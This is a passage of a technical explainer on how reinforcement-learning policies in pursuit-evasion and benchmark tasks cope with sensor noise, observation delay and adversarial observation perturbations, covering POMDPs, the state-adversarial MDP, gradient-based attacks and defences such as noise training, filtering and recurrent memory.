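# How reinforcement-learning policies cope with noisy, delayed or manipulated observations in adversarial games

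## What a policy observes and how that information can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training mostly takes place in simulation, where the software can supply the exact position and speed of every object at every moment. Outside the simulator, sensors err, messages arrive late, and an opponent may tamper with the readings. A policy that learned from exact information often plays much worse under these conditions. How much worse depends on the kind of fault, how the policy was trained, and whether an opponent exploits the fault.

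### The decision problem

A chase between two robots contains all the basic concepts. Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, built one with a four-legged robot as the pursuer and a person or a second robot as the evader. The state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as far as it matters for what happens next. Here it is mainly the position and heading of the evader relative to the pursuer. The pursuer's action is a pair of commands, one for forward speed and one for turning. After each action comes a reward, which in this work is minus the squared distance between the two, with a bonus once the pursuer gets within about 0.9 metres. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

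G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ from state s after action a. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy that receives the exact state therefore does not need to remember earlier states or actions.

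Researchers train exact-state policies, and normally run them, on exact measurements of the game's physical state. Laboratory hardware can come close to providing these. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased a simulated evader through an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres, while a motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position and orientation 200 times a second. An exact physical state does not include the opponent's plans. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated one pursuer that received the evader's exact relative position but still only trailed behind it, because its input did not include the evader's next turn.

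A pursuer with a camera receives an observation instead of the state. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each one given the true state and the last action. Since one observation may fit several states, earlier observations and actions can help the pursuer tell those states apart. It can base its action on this whole history or on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the current state inferred from the history. To update the belief, the pursuer carries the old one forward through the transition probabilities, multiplies the result for each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1 (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*).

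This example applies the rule to invented numbers. The evader hides behind the left or right pillar with equal probability, and the detector names the correct side 80 per cent of the time. One "left" reading raises the probability of left to 0.8. A second "left" reading raises it to 0.94 if the evader stays put, or to 0.89 if the evader switches sides with probability 0.2 between readings. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot raise the probability of either side above 0.8.

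Practical systems often keep a cruder estimate than the full belief. The robot of Bajcsy and colleagues uses a Kalman filter, a standard estimator, to produce a best guess of the relative position and a measure of its uncertainty. The pursuers in *R2PS* (2025) keep a set of positions that the evader could occupy. A sighting reduces the set to a single position, and each step without one adds the neighbouring positions and removes any that the pursuers can rule out.

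So far the evader has been part of the environment. In a Markov game it also chooses actions, and the next state depends on both players' actions, so the transition probabilities become p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). The game is zero-sum if one player always gains exactly what the other loses. Its value is the expected payoff that the pursuer can guarantee itself and that the evader can prevent it from exceeding. If the evader follows a fixed rule, the pursuer can treat that rule as part of the environment, and the game reduces to an MDP or a POMDP. Most training relies on this reduction, which fails as soon as the evader adapts to what the pursuer does.

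### Three faults in the pursuer's information

An observation perturbation is any difference between the true state and what the policy receives, while the true state itself stays as it was.

Random sensor noise is the easiest kind of observation error to reason about. Each reading is the true value plus an error drawn from a probability distribution unrelated to the pursuer's interests, which the POMDP describes exactly. In the aerial game of tag in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), for instance, each drone receives its own state exactly and the opponent's position with a Gaussian (bell-curve) error. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging four readings of a stationary target halves the typical error. A moving target allows less averaging because old readings go out of date.

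A delayed observation can be perfectly accurate about the wrong moment. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes a constant observation delay of τ time steps as

oₜ = sₜ₋τ

so the policy acts at time t on the state of τ steps earlier. The size of the resulting error depends on how much has happened since. In the simulations of Bajcsy and colleagues the evader's top speed is 2.5 metres per second, so an observation 0.2 seconds old can misplace it by half a metre, while for an evader that stands still the error is zero. Delay also breaks the Markov assumption from the policy's side. The old state alone no longer settles what comes next, because the actions that the pursuer has taken in the meantime matter too, and delayed decision processes restore the assumption by adding those actions to the input. On real networks the delay varies from step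 to step, and some messages never arrive.

The last fault comes from an attacker, who reads the true state s and passes the policy another state ν(s), chosen to lower the return. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that steers by GPS and hits a wall because its reported location is slightly off. The problem would be trivial without a limit on the attacker, so the attacker must choose from a set of permitted observations close to s. This set is often defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in any component of the observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

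Noise and attacks can produce errors of the same size but have very different effects. Suppose the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. Noise shifts the evader's observed position too far left about as often as too far right, so averaging cancels much of the error. An attacker can shift it too far left on exactly those steps where the pursuer is about to close in from the right, and averaging cannot cancel errors that all point the same way. Zhang and colleagues hold that a POMDP cannot represent such an attack because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance, whereas the worst perturbation depends on the policy under attack. Experimenters who test attacks therefore report both the natural return, measured without perturbation, and the worst-found return, the lowest under any attack they tried.

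Policies in physical contests face several of these faults at once. *AgilePE* (2026) trains drones for pursuit and evasion in a simulator that includes communication delay, then flies them in the real world with noisy sensors.

### Changes to the world itself

A pursuer can miss because its sensors are faulty or because the floor is slippery, but on a slippery floor its information may still be perfect. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into separate factors, including the probability p(o | s) of an observation given the state and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of the next state given the current state and action. Sensor noise changes the first factor, while friction and wind affect the second. If friction changes, the best action in a given state may change too,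 and even a pursuer with perfect sensors would then have to relearn it. If only the sensor is faulty and the evader behaves as before, the best action for each true state stays the same, but the pursuer cannot tell which state it is in.

An opponent's move changes the true state of the game. When the evader dodges left, for example, an accurate sensor registers the change. If it instead throws a decoy that makes the camera register a dodge to the left, only the observation changes. One opponent can do both, which is a reason to analyze the two effects separately even when they occur together.

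A correct sensor and a faulty one can be impossible to tell apart from their readings alone. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a correct camera. If the probability of starting on the left changes to 0.3 and the camera also starts to mirror its image, the camera still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time. The image can reveal the mirroring only when the agent moves.

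The separation holds for only a single step. A wrong observation leads to a wrong action, which leads to a different true state from which the next error starts. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as the difference between such attacks and those on an ordinary image classifier, which processes each input independently.

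Benchmarks now test different kinds of disturbance separately. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has separate modules that disturb observations, actions and the environment. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats delay as a further category because it does not fit neatly into any single component of the MDP. In its comparison of 14 robust training methods, the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A method designed for manipulated observations also came first under disturbed actions, and one that trains on varied physics came first under both changed physics and delayed execution. Success against one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence about performance against another.

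### Removable and irreducible loss

When an exact-state policy does badly on faulty observations, two causes are at work. The policy takes each reading at face value, where a policy trained on such readings might average them or allow for the lag. And some of the information is simply gone, so that even the best conceivable policy would do worse than before. Three returns separate the causes:

- A is the best return with exact states.
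- B is the best return that any policy with memory can get from the faulty observations.
- C is the return of the exact-state policy when it runs on the faulty observations.

The total loss then splits as

A − C = (B − C) + (A − B)

The difference B − C is the removable loss, which better training could recover. The difference A − B is the irreducible loss. Neither can be negative. B is at least C because B is the best result over a set of policies that includes the exact-state policy. A is at least B because a player with exact states could always add the faults artificially and then follow the best policy for faulty observations. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) expresses the second inequality as an upper bound on the value of the POMDP, given by the value of the fully observed process. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues,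 2023) studies A − B for late observations and calls it the "gap".

Suppose A = 100, C = 40, and a policy retrained on the faulty observations reaches 75. The total loss is 60. B is at least 75, because the retrained policy is one of the candidates for B. At least 35 points of the loss were therefore removable, and at most 25 are irreducible. If a better training method later reaches 90, these bounds become 50 and 10. Experiments can only move the bounds in this direction. A hundred failed attempts to beat 75 would not show that the remaining 25 points are irreducible, because the training may have stalled each time or the policies may have had too little memory.

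Showing that some of the loss is irreducible requires an upper bound on B, which must hold for every possible policy. Krale and colleagues note that the methods that find good policies for large POMDPs give a lower bound on the best value but typically no upper bound, and that finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general. Their small example, called Guessing, can be retold with an evader behind one of two doors, each with probability 0.5. The pursuer may open one door, which ends the game with a reward of 1 if the evader is there and 0 otherwise. Or it may wait, in which case the evader changes doors with probability 0.2 and the pursuer learns nothing. The best return is 1 with exact information but 0.5 without it, because waiting never improves the guess. This argument shows, without an experiment, that no policy can avoid losing half the return.

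Larger problems rarely allow such a direct argument, so researchers usually find an upper bound by analysing an easier problem in which the policy receives the missing information after a delay. For Guessing with γ = 0.95 (a value chosen here for illustration), the bounds are as follows.

| When the pursuer learns the true state | Upper bound on B | Irreducible loss is at least |
|---|---|---|
| After one wait, the current state | 0.95 | 0.05 |
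| One step late | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Two steps late | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Never (the actual problem) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each bound is valid, and the longer the assumed lag, the closer it gets to the truth and the more computation it takes.

In real experiments, experimenters rarely know A, so they use the return of their own exact-state policy instead. The limit of 25 points then applies to the shortfall against that policy, which may not be the best one. Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained to withstand attacks scored noticeably higher in several environments, even with no attacker present. Attacks cause a more serious problem. When noise or delay has fixed statistics, running enough episodes gives an accurate estimate of the retrained policy's average return. Under attack, the 75 is only the lowest return found so far. A stronger attack might reduce it to 50, in which case B could also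 be lower than 75.

The opponent must also be the same in all three returns. In work by Bajcsy and colleagues, pursuers with exact physical states took about as long to catch an evader that moved at random as one trained by reinforcement learning, whereas an evader computed by game theory fully exploited the interaction. A loss measured against the random evader may be a poor guide to the loss against the game-theoretic one. If the opponent adapts, the natural replacements for A and B are the values of the game with exact and with faulty information.

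### Benchmarks and algorithms

Most experiments on faulty observations use single-agent benchmarks, mainly walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and old Atari video games. No other player in these tasks learns or adapts, so we cannot assume that the results apply to games with an opponent.

In the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Walker and Ant, the policy applies torque to a robot's joints to move the robot forward as far as possible without falling. *Admissable* (2026) lists observations of 11, 17 and 105 numbers for the three tasks, respectively, and actions of 3, 6 and 8 numbers. Atari policies choose from a short list of joystick moves. In Pong, the most common Atari game in this literature, the score ranges from −21 to +21.

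Three learning algorithms recur, all of which store what they learn in neural networks:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that would follow each action in a short list and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps, using fresh experience from the current policy, and suits continuous actions such as torques.
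- SAC (soft actor-critic) also handles continuous actions, reuses stored experience, and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random.

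## Random noise: how much a policy trained on exact states loses

A policy has to act on each reading before the next one arrives, so its mistakes can compound even though random errors largely cancel out over a long record of readings.

### How a reading error grows

A system with a single number as its state already shows the mechanism. Let x be a robot's deviation from its proper position, and suppose that without control the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step, roughly as the tilt of a pole balanced on its end does. The policy reads x plus an error n, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and pushes back with k times the reading:

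xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − k(xₜ + nₜ)

With exact readings the best choice is k = 1.1, which removes any deviation in one step. With noisy readings the same policy removes the old deviation but creates a new one of −1.1n. If the reward is minus the squared deviation, the average reward per step falls from 0 to −1.21σ². The best policy for noisy readings uses a much gentler push, k ≈ 0.19, and averages −0.21σ² per step. Remembering earlier readings doesn't help in this system, because after each gentle push the best forecast of the next deviation is zero, whatever those readings were. Of the 1.21σ² lost per step, σ² is therefore removable and 0.21σ² is irreducible.

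Neural networks have a further weakness because they learn only from the states that come up in training, whereas the rule above responds in proportion to any deviation, however large. A robot that walks well on exact readings seldom stumbles while it trains. Once noise makes it stumble, its next action is little better than a guess and may carry it further from the states it trained on. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, describe the same compounding of errors in policies that imitate another policy, and they counter it by adding to the training data the states that the imitator itself reaches.

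Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast such deviations grow. They start two copies of a simulation a tiny distance apart and let the same policy control both. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the distance between the copies changes,

λ = (1/t) ln(|sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

in the limit of a very small initial distance and a very long run. If λ is negative, the copies converge and the system forgets the disturbance. If λ is positive, they separate exponentially. The motion is chaotic when λ is positive but the exponents for all directions add up to a negative number, so that the copies separate yet stay within a bounded region.

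The experiments covered seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with an initial distance of 10⁻⁴ and runs of 1,000 steps. Without any control, λ was zero on every task, so the policies caused any growth or decay. Policies trained with SAC and with TD3, a related algorithm, had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, every algorithm produced chaos. The table gives the exponents for DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions. It also shows the results when Young and Pugeault added a training penalty on the spread of the predicted futures. The doubling times are calculated from λ, assuming t counts steps.

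| Task | λ | Steps for a deviation to double | λ with penalty | Effect of penalty on reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | 21 | −0.028 | – |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 28 | 0.023 | higher |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 47 | 0.024 | higher |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 4 | 0.065 | similar |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 4 | 0.141 | higher |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 5 | 0.111 | higher |
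| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 21 | 0.028 | similar |

For the walking robot, a deviation grows about 3,000-fold every 50 steps until it is as large as the robot's ordinary movements. In one demonstration with an SAC policy, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps.

The exponent describes a single disturbance of the true state, however, and a chaotic motion can still earn a steady reward. Under DreamerV3, the balanced pole wandered but stayed in a region of high reward. In the four walking and running tasks, the reward diverged along with the motion. Chaos explains how a tiny error can matter, but the exponent predicts poorly how much reward a policy will lose to noise, so that loss has to be measured in experiments with noise. The penalty reduced the exponent most for the standing walker, yet reward under Gaussian noise hardly changed there.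 On the swing-up task, both the exponent and the reward under noise rose.

### Losses on the walking benchmarks

The usual reference figures come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They trained PPO policies without noise and then added uniform noise, in which every error between −ε and +ε is equally likely. Each return is averaged over 50 episodes.

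| Task | Budget ε | Natural return | Return with uniform noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 34% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 33% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 23% |

Ant received errors three times as large as Walker2d did and lost less than a quarter as much, so the size of the noise cannot explain this order. Balance is a more likely explanation. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, and if either falls, the episode ends and it earns no more reward. Ant stands on four legs. HalfCheetah has only two, but its episode continues after it tips over. Noise raised the standard deviation of HalfCheetah's returns between episodes from 98 to 1,378, so some episodes must have gone far worse than others.

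No experiment in the paper tests this explanation. Each row describes a single policy, chosen for its median robustness among 21 training runs, so another policy for the same task could lose a different amount. A deliberate attack with the same budget drove the Ant policy's return below zero, so its small loss under random noise does not show general robustness.

Classical, hand-designed controllers are also sensitive to noise. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), drones used a camera to keep a target in view. Visual noise reduced the reward of two PPO policies by 25 and 27 per cent, and that of two classical controllers by 37 and 39 per cent. Without noise, the classical controllers tracked the target more accurately than the PPO policies, which may partly explain why their reward fell further.

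### Noise during training

The simplest remedy is to train on noisy readings. At each step the simulator adds a random error to the true state and passes the sum to the policy, while the reward still depends on the true state. Training then favours actions that work well on average over the errors. In the one-number system it would lower k from 1.1 towards 0.19. The errors also push the policy into bad states during training, so it learns to recover from them. Both effects reduce the removable loss. But the readings stay as inaccurate as before, and a policy without memory still has only the latest one.

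*Robust Gymnasium* compares PPO policies trained with and without noise, testing both with noise. On HalfCheetah, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.15, returns fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell more for the policies trained without noise.

Rodić (2025) makes the same comparison on a simulated multi-lane motorway in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a student thesis at Delft University of Technology. Plain PPO's return fell from about 30 without noise to about 10 at σ = 0.5. A policy trained with noise still achieved more than 18 at that level, so training with noise prevented at least 8 of the roughly 20 points of loss.

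Builders of physical robots also rely on the method. The controllers in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) drive a skid-steer loader, a compact construction machine, using its pitch angle and wheel speeds. Those trained without simulated sensor noise did not work reliably on the real machine. In *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots* (2026), rally performance drops from 80 to 55 per cent if training ignores faults in the ball readings. The training that reached 80 per cent added noise to the ball's path and also hid the ball whenever it rose above the sensors' field of view, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to noise alone.

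### Averaging and filtering

Averaging is a way to use earlier readings that takes little computation. If the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a typical random error of σ/√n, but it lags behind a moving target by half the time the readings span. The following example assumes 20 readings a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and gives the root-mean-square error from noise and lag together, in centimetres.

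| Readings averaged | Target at rest | Target at 0.5 m/s | Target at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 44 |

Averaging four readings almost doubles the error against a fast target, because the average lags behind the target's current position. A Kalman filter avoids most of this lag by estimating the target's velocity and projecting its position forward. The filter errs when the target turns, which an evader has an incentive to do.

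A low-pass filter replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to recent values. For readings xₜ at intervals of h seconds, the filtered value yₜ is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (h/τ)(xₜ − yₜ₋₁)

where a larger time constant τ gives more smoothing and more lag. Engineers sometimes apply such a filter to the policy's output instead. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), a filter with τ = 0.3 smooths the commands that swing up a pole on a real cart. It suppresses rapid jerks, but the policy still receives every noisy reading. Because the same filter ran during training, the policy could learn to allow for the lag.

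Averaging also needs independent errors. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor for each additional step between readings, averaging four readings reduces the typical error by only 6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for independent errors. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, such as that caused by a camera mounted slightly off-centre.

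### Policies with memory

A recurrent network, most commonly an LSTM (long short-term memory), carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, so it can learn its own filter. It can use the information in past readings, which noise training alone leaves unused. But a network trained on exact readings gains little from learning to average them, because the latest reading is already correct.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LSTM policies trained without noise. Under the same uniform noise, these policies lost a smaller share of their return than the memoryless policies on every task: 21 per cent on Hopper, 7 on Walker2d, and 4 on both Ant and HalfCheetah. But their return without noise was lower on three of the four tasks, including Walker2d, where it was 2785 rather than 4472. With noise, the memoryless policy still had a higher return on Walker2d, 3007 to 2578, and a slightly higher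 one on HalfCheetah. These returns would matter more than the percentages to someone choosing a policy for a robot with noisy sensors.

Rodić found a similar reversal when balancing a pole on a cart, where the maximum return is 500. The memoryless PPO policy scored nearly 500 without noise and about 160 at σ = 0.5. The LSTM policy scored 229 points less without noise and 132 more at σ = 0.5, so it was mediocre at both noise levels. The highest noise level, σ = 0.5, is extreme for this task because an episode ends once the pole tilts by more than 0.21 radians, and the typical error in the angle was more than twice that.

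The thesis measures robustness as a policy's average return over all noise levels divided by its return without noise, which favours policies with a low noise-free return. By this measure, the results section ranks the LSTM policy first on the pole task, but the conclusion ranks the noise-trained memoryless policy first on both tasks. The thesis also gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. These contradictions make it unclear whether memory or noise training works better, although both beat plain PPO under heavy noise.

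In other studies, memory helps partly because some information is missing altogether. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that, in a simulated cancer treatment, recurrent policies had only a small advantage when full information was available, but a large one when the readings were noisy and the number of healthy cells was hidden. Because both changes were made together, the effect of noise cannot be separated out.

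The need for memory is easier to establish in air hockey. Fan and Obst simulated a robot arm that defends a goal against a single launched puck and loses track of it for up to half a second. They built pairs of shots in which the puck is in the same place when tracking stops but is heading for opposite sides of the goal. A memoryless policy reacts to both shots in the same way, so it must miss at least one. A DreamerV3 policy with memory clearly outperformed a memoryless PPO policy, and its save rate dropped sharply when Fan and Obst erased its memory at the moment tracking failed.

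Fan and Obst then trained smaller networks to copy the DreamerV3 policy. One network's memory consists of 64 leaky averages, each with its own learned time constant, so it is in effect a bank of low-pass filters. When tracking was lost for 400 milliseconds, this network saved as many shots as a GRU, a standard recurrent network with a more complicated update, while using 88 per cent fewer parameters in its memory. It saved more shots than the GRU when the puck readings had 5 millimetres of added noise, which was absent from both networks' training. Simple filters probably suffice here because a sliding puck keeps nearly the same velocity between bounces. The task has no opponent who could change the puck's course while it is hidden.

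A recurrent policy can also win partly because it counts steps. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found that this explained much of an LSTM's advantage over memoryless networks in a grid world. When a memoryless network received the step number as an extra input, it came within 5 points of the LSTM. The same study estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in success takes about ten paired training runs. Rodić used five, and the comparison on the walking benchmarks used one selected policy of each kind per task.

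### How the kind of noise changes the result

The observation disruptor in *Robust Gymnasium* adds Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift at chosen intervals. These settings matter as much as the noise level. On Ant, PPO lost more return when its observations were disturbed every 50 steps than when they were disturbed just as strongly every 100 steps. The example code on the *Observation Disruptor* page of Robust Gymnasium's documentation draws a single random number and adds it to every component of the observation. The readings for a robot's left and right knees then shift by the same amount, so the difference between them stays exact. Rodić drew a separate error for each component, which corrupts such differences as well. Two experiments with σ = 0.1 may therefore present quite different problems.

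Another test in *Robust Gymnasium* draws noise uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the policy mostly faces a constant offset.

Training on zero-mean noise can make a policy more sensitive to such an offset. Suppose every reading in the one-number system is too high by b. The exact-state policy, with k = 1.1, settles at a deviation of −1.1b. The policy tuned to random noise, with k ≈ 0.19, settles at −2.1b, because its weaker pushes let the deviation grow further before balancing it. A policy with memory could estimate b from how the readings respond to its pushes, but it would learn to do so only if its training included offsets.

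*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) found a comparable contrast in robot hands. Policies trained with Gaussian errors of 1 centimetre in the estimated position of the parts kept more than 60 per cent performance when the random errors grew to 3 centimetres. With a large constant offset, however, the policy that assembles a syringe did worse than one that received no position estimates and relied on the hand's joint sensors.

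Errors that persist for several steps lie between these two cases. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each error keeps up to 90 per cent of the previous one and adds a fresh random part. At the highest setting, SAC's final return on HalfCheetah fell from 8920 to −42, and PPO's on the pole task fell from 500 to 53, even though the policies were exposed to the noise throughout training. But carrying over 90 per cent of each error also raises the noise's variance to 5.3 times that of the fresh part alone, if the fresh part stays the same size. The experiment did not hold the variance constant, so its results do not separate the effect of correlation from that of larger errors.

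## Worst-case noise: the formal model and the attacks

Within the same budget, an attacker can do far more damage than random noise, because the errors it introduces need not cancel out. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible targets of attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attack on observations does not change the rules of the game or the policy's network.

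### The state-adversarial decision process

The SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues divides each time step into three moves:

1. The attacker sees the true state s and picks an observation ŝ = ν(s) from the permitted set B(s).
2. The policy receives ŝ and draws an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The game moves from the true state s to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

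In most experiments, the budget ε defines B(s). The attacker's rule ν depends only on the current state and does not change during play. The attacker knows the policy's action probabilities but must choose ŝ before the policy draws its action.

For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the strongest attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

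V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The term in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The inner sum averages this term over the next states, and the outer sum averages over the policy's actions. The attacker picks the permitted observation that gives the lowest average. The false observation ŝ affects only the policy's probabilities, while the transition probabilities and the reward depend on the true state s.

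The equation can also be used to calculate V. One starts from any guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to all states. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size. The method requires a list of all states, which is possible for small games but not for a walking robot.

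### A game with three states

Zhang and colleagues analyze a game in which the states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring. At each step the player either stays or moves to the next state. The player earns 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The transitions printed in the appendix for S2 and S3 contradict the paper's results, which the rules given here reproduce. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The attacker may show the player any of the three states, regardless of the true state.

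Without an attacker, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which earns 100 from every starting state. The attacker defeats this policy by showing S2 when the player is in S1, and S1 when the player is in S2 or S3. The player then takes the wrong action in every state, so it never earns anything.

The table gives the returns of several memoryless policies under the strongest attack. The last two rows are additional calculations with the same rules.

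| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

There are eight deterministic policies, which always take the same action on a given observation. Six of them stay on some observations and move on others, so the attacker can keep their reward at zero by always triggering the wrong action. "Always stay" and "always move" ignore the observation, so the attacker cannot influence them, but the first earns nothing from S1 and the second earns little from any state. Tossing a coin also ignores the observation, and it earns 50 from each of the three states. No deterministic policy earns at least that much from all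 three. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

In the last two rows, staying with probability 0.99 rather than 0.9 raises the return from S2 but lowers it from S1, so neither policy is better overall. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy in this game is best from every state. To earn the full 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must always stay when it observes either of them. It must also stay when it observes S1, because otherwise the attacker can show it S1 while it is in S2 or S3 and make it lose reward. But a policy that always stays earns nothing when it starts in S1, where a coin toss would earn 50. A designer who knows where episodes begin can still look for the policy with the highest return from that state.

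A player with memory that knows it starts in S1 can avoid the whole loss of 100 points. It can ignore all observations, move once and then stay forever, which earns 100. No memoryless policy can avoid all of this loss. The example is extreme because the transitions are deterministic, so the player can track its position from its own actions alone.

The attacker also cannot influence a policy that gives the same action probabilities for every permitted observation. More generally, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by the largest change in those probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, which motivates training smooth policies.

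### Attacks that look one step ahead

In 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues attacked Atari policies with a single gradient step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker defines a number J that grows as the policy's preferred action becomes less likely. It then calculates the gradient of J, which is a list of how strongly J responds to each component of the input, and moves every component by the full budget in the direction that raises J:

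ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ)

The step is powerful because it makes many small changes that all push an action's score in the same direction. If the score depends equally on n inputs, these changes shift it n times as far as a change to one input would, whereas errors of the same size with random signs typically shift it only √n times as far. An attacker therefore has ten times the effect of random errors with 100 inputs, and a hundred times with 10,000. Real networks are only approximately linear over such small changes, but the comparison explains why images, which have many inputs, are so easy to attack.

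Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually finds a more damaging observation by taking several smaller steps and returning to the permitted set after each one. Zhang and colleagues ran ten such steps against DQN policies on Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range, or one brightness level. The Pong policy went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21. The score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

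A policy with continuous actions has no preferred button for the attacker to suppress. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks instead for the observation that changes the action most. If the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the attacker maximizes

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

which is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on components in which the policy normally varies little. At ŝ = s this expression has its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the search has to begin with a random nudge. The attack needs no estimate of future reward, but the largest change of action need not be the most harmful. A pursuer that turns twice as sharply as it meant to may still catch the evader.

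Attacks guided by a value function address this weakness. The function Q(s, a) estimates the return if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The attacker looks for the false observation ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated return when the true state is s but the policy chooses its action based on ŝ. An earlier version by Pattanaik and colleagues mistakenly evaluated Q at the false state, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more effective.

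PPO learns only V(s), the value of a state, and not Q. An attacker who minimizes V(ŝ) finds the observation with the lowest estimated value, but the policy may well react to it sensibly. For example, a pursuer that believes the evader is getting away will speed up, which is often the right thing to do anyway.

For this reason, the attacker in the robust Sarsa (RS) attack learns a new Q function by watching the fixed policy play. A penalty during training keeps Q from changing sharply with small changes in the action, because such sharp changes would send the attacker's search in the wrong direction. But Q still predicts returns for a policy that receives correct observations from the next step onwards. The attacker therefore chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, although it will attack again at the next step.

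### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Planning a whole sequence of perturbations sounds harder than choosing one, yet it is a familiar problem. If the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, just as a pursuer can treat an evader that follows a fixed rule. What remains is an ordinary MDP:

- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the policy.
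- The next state follows with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
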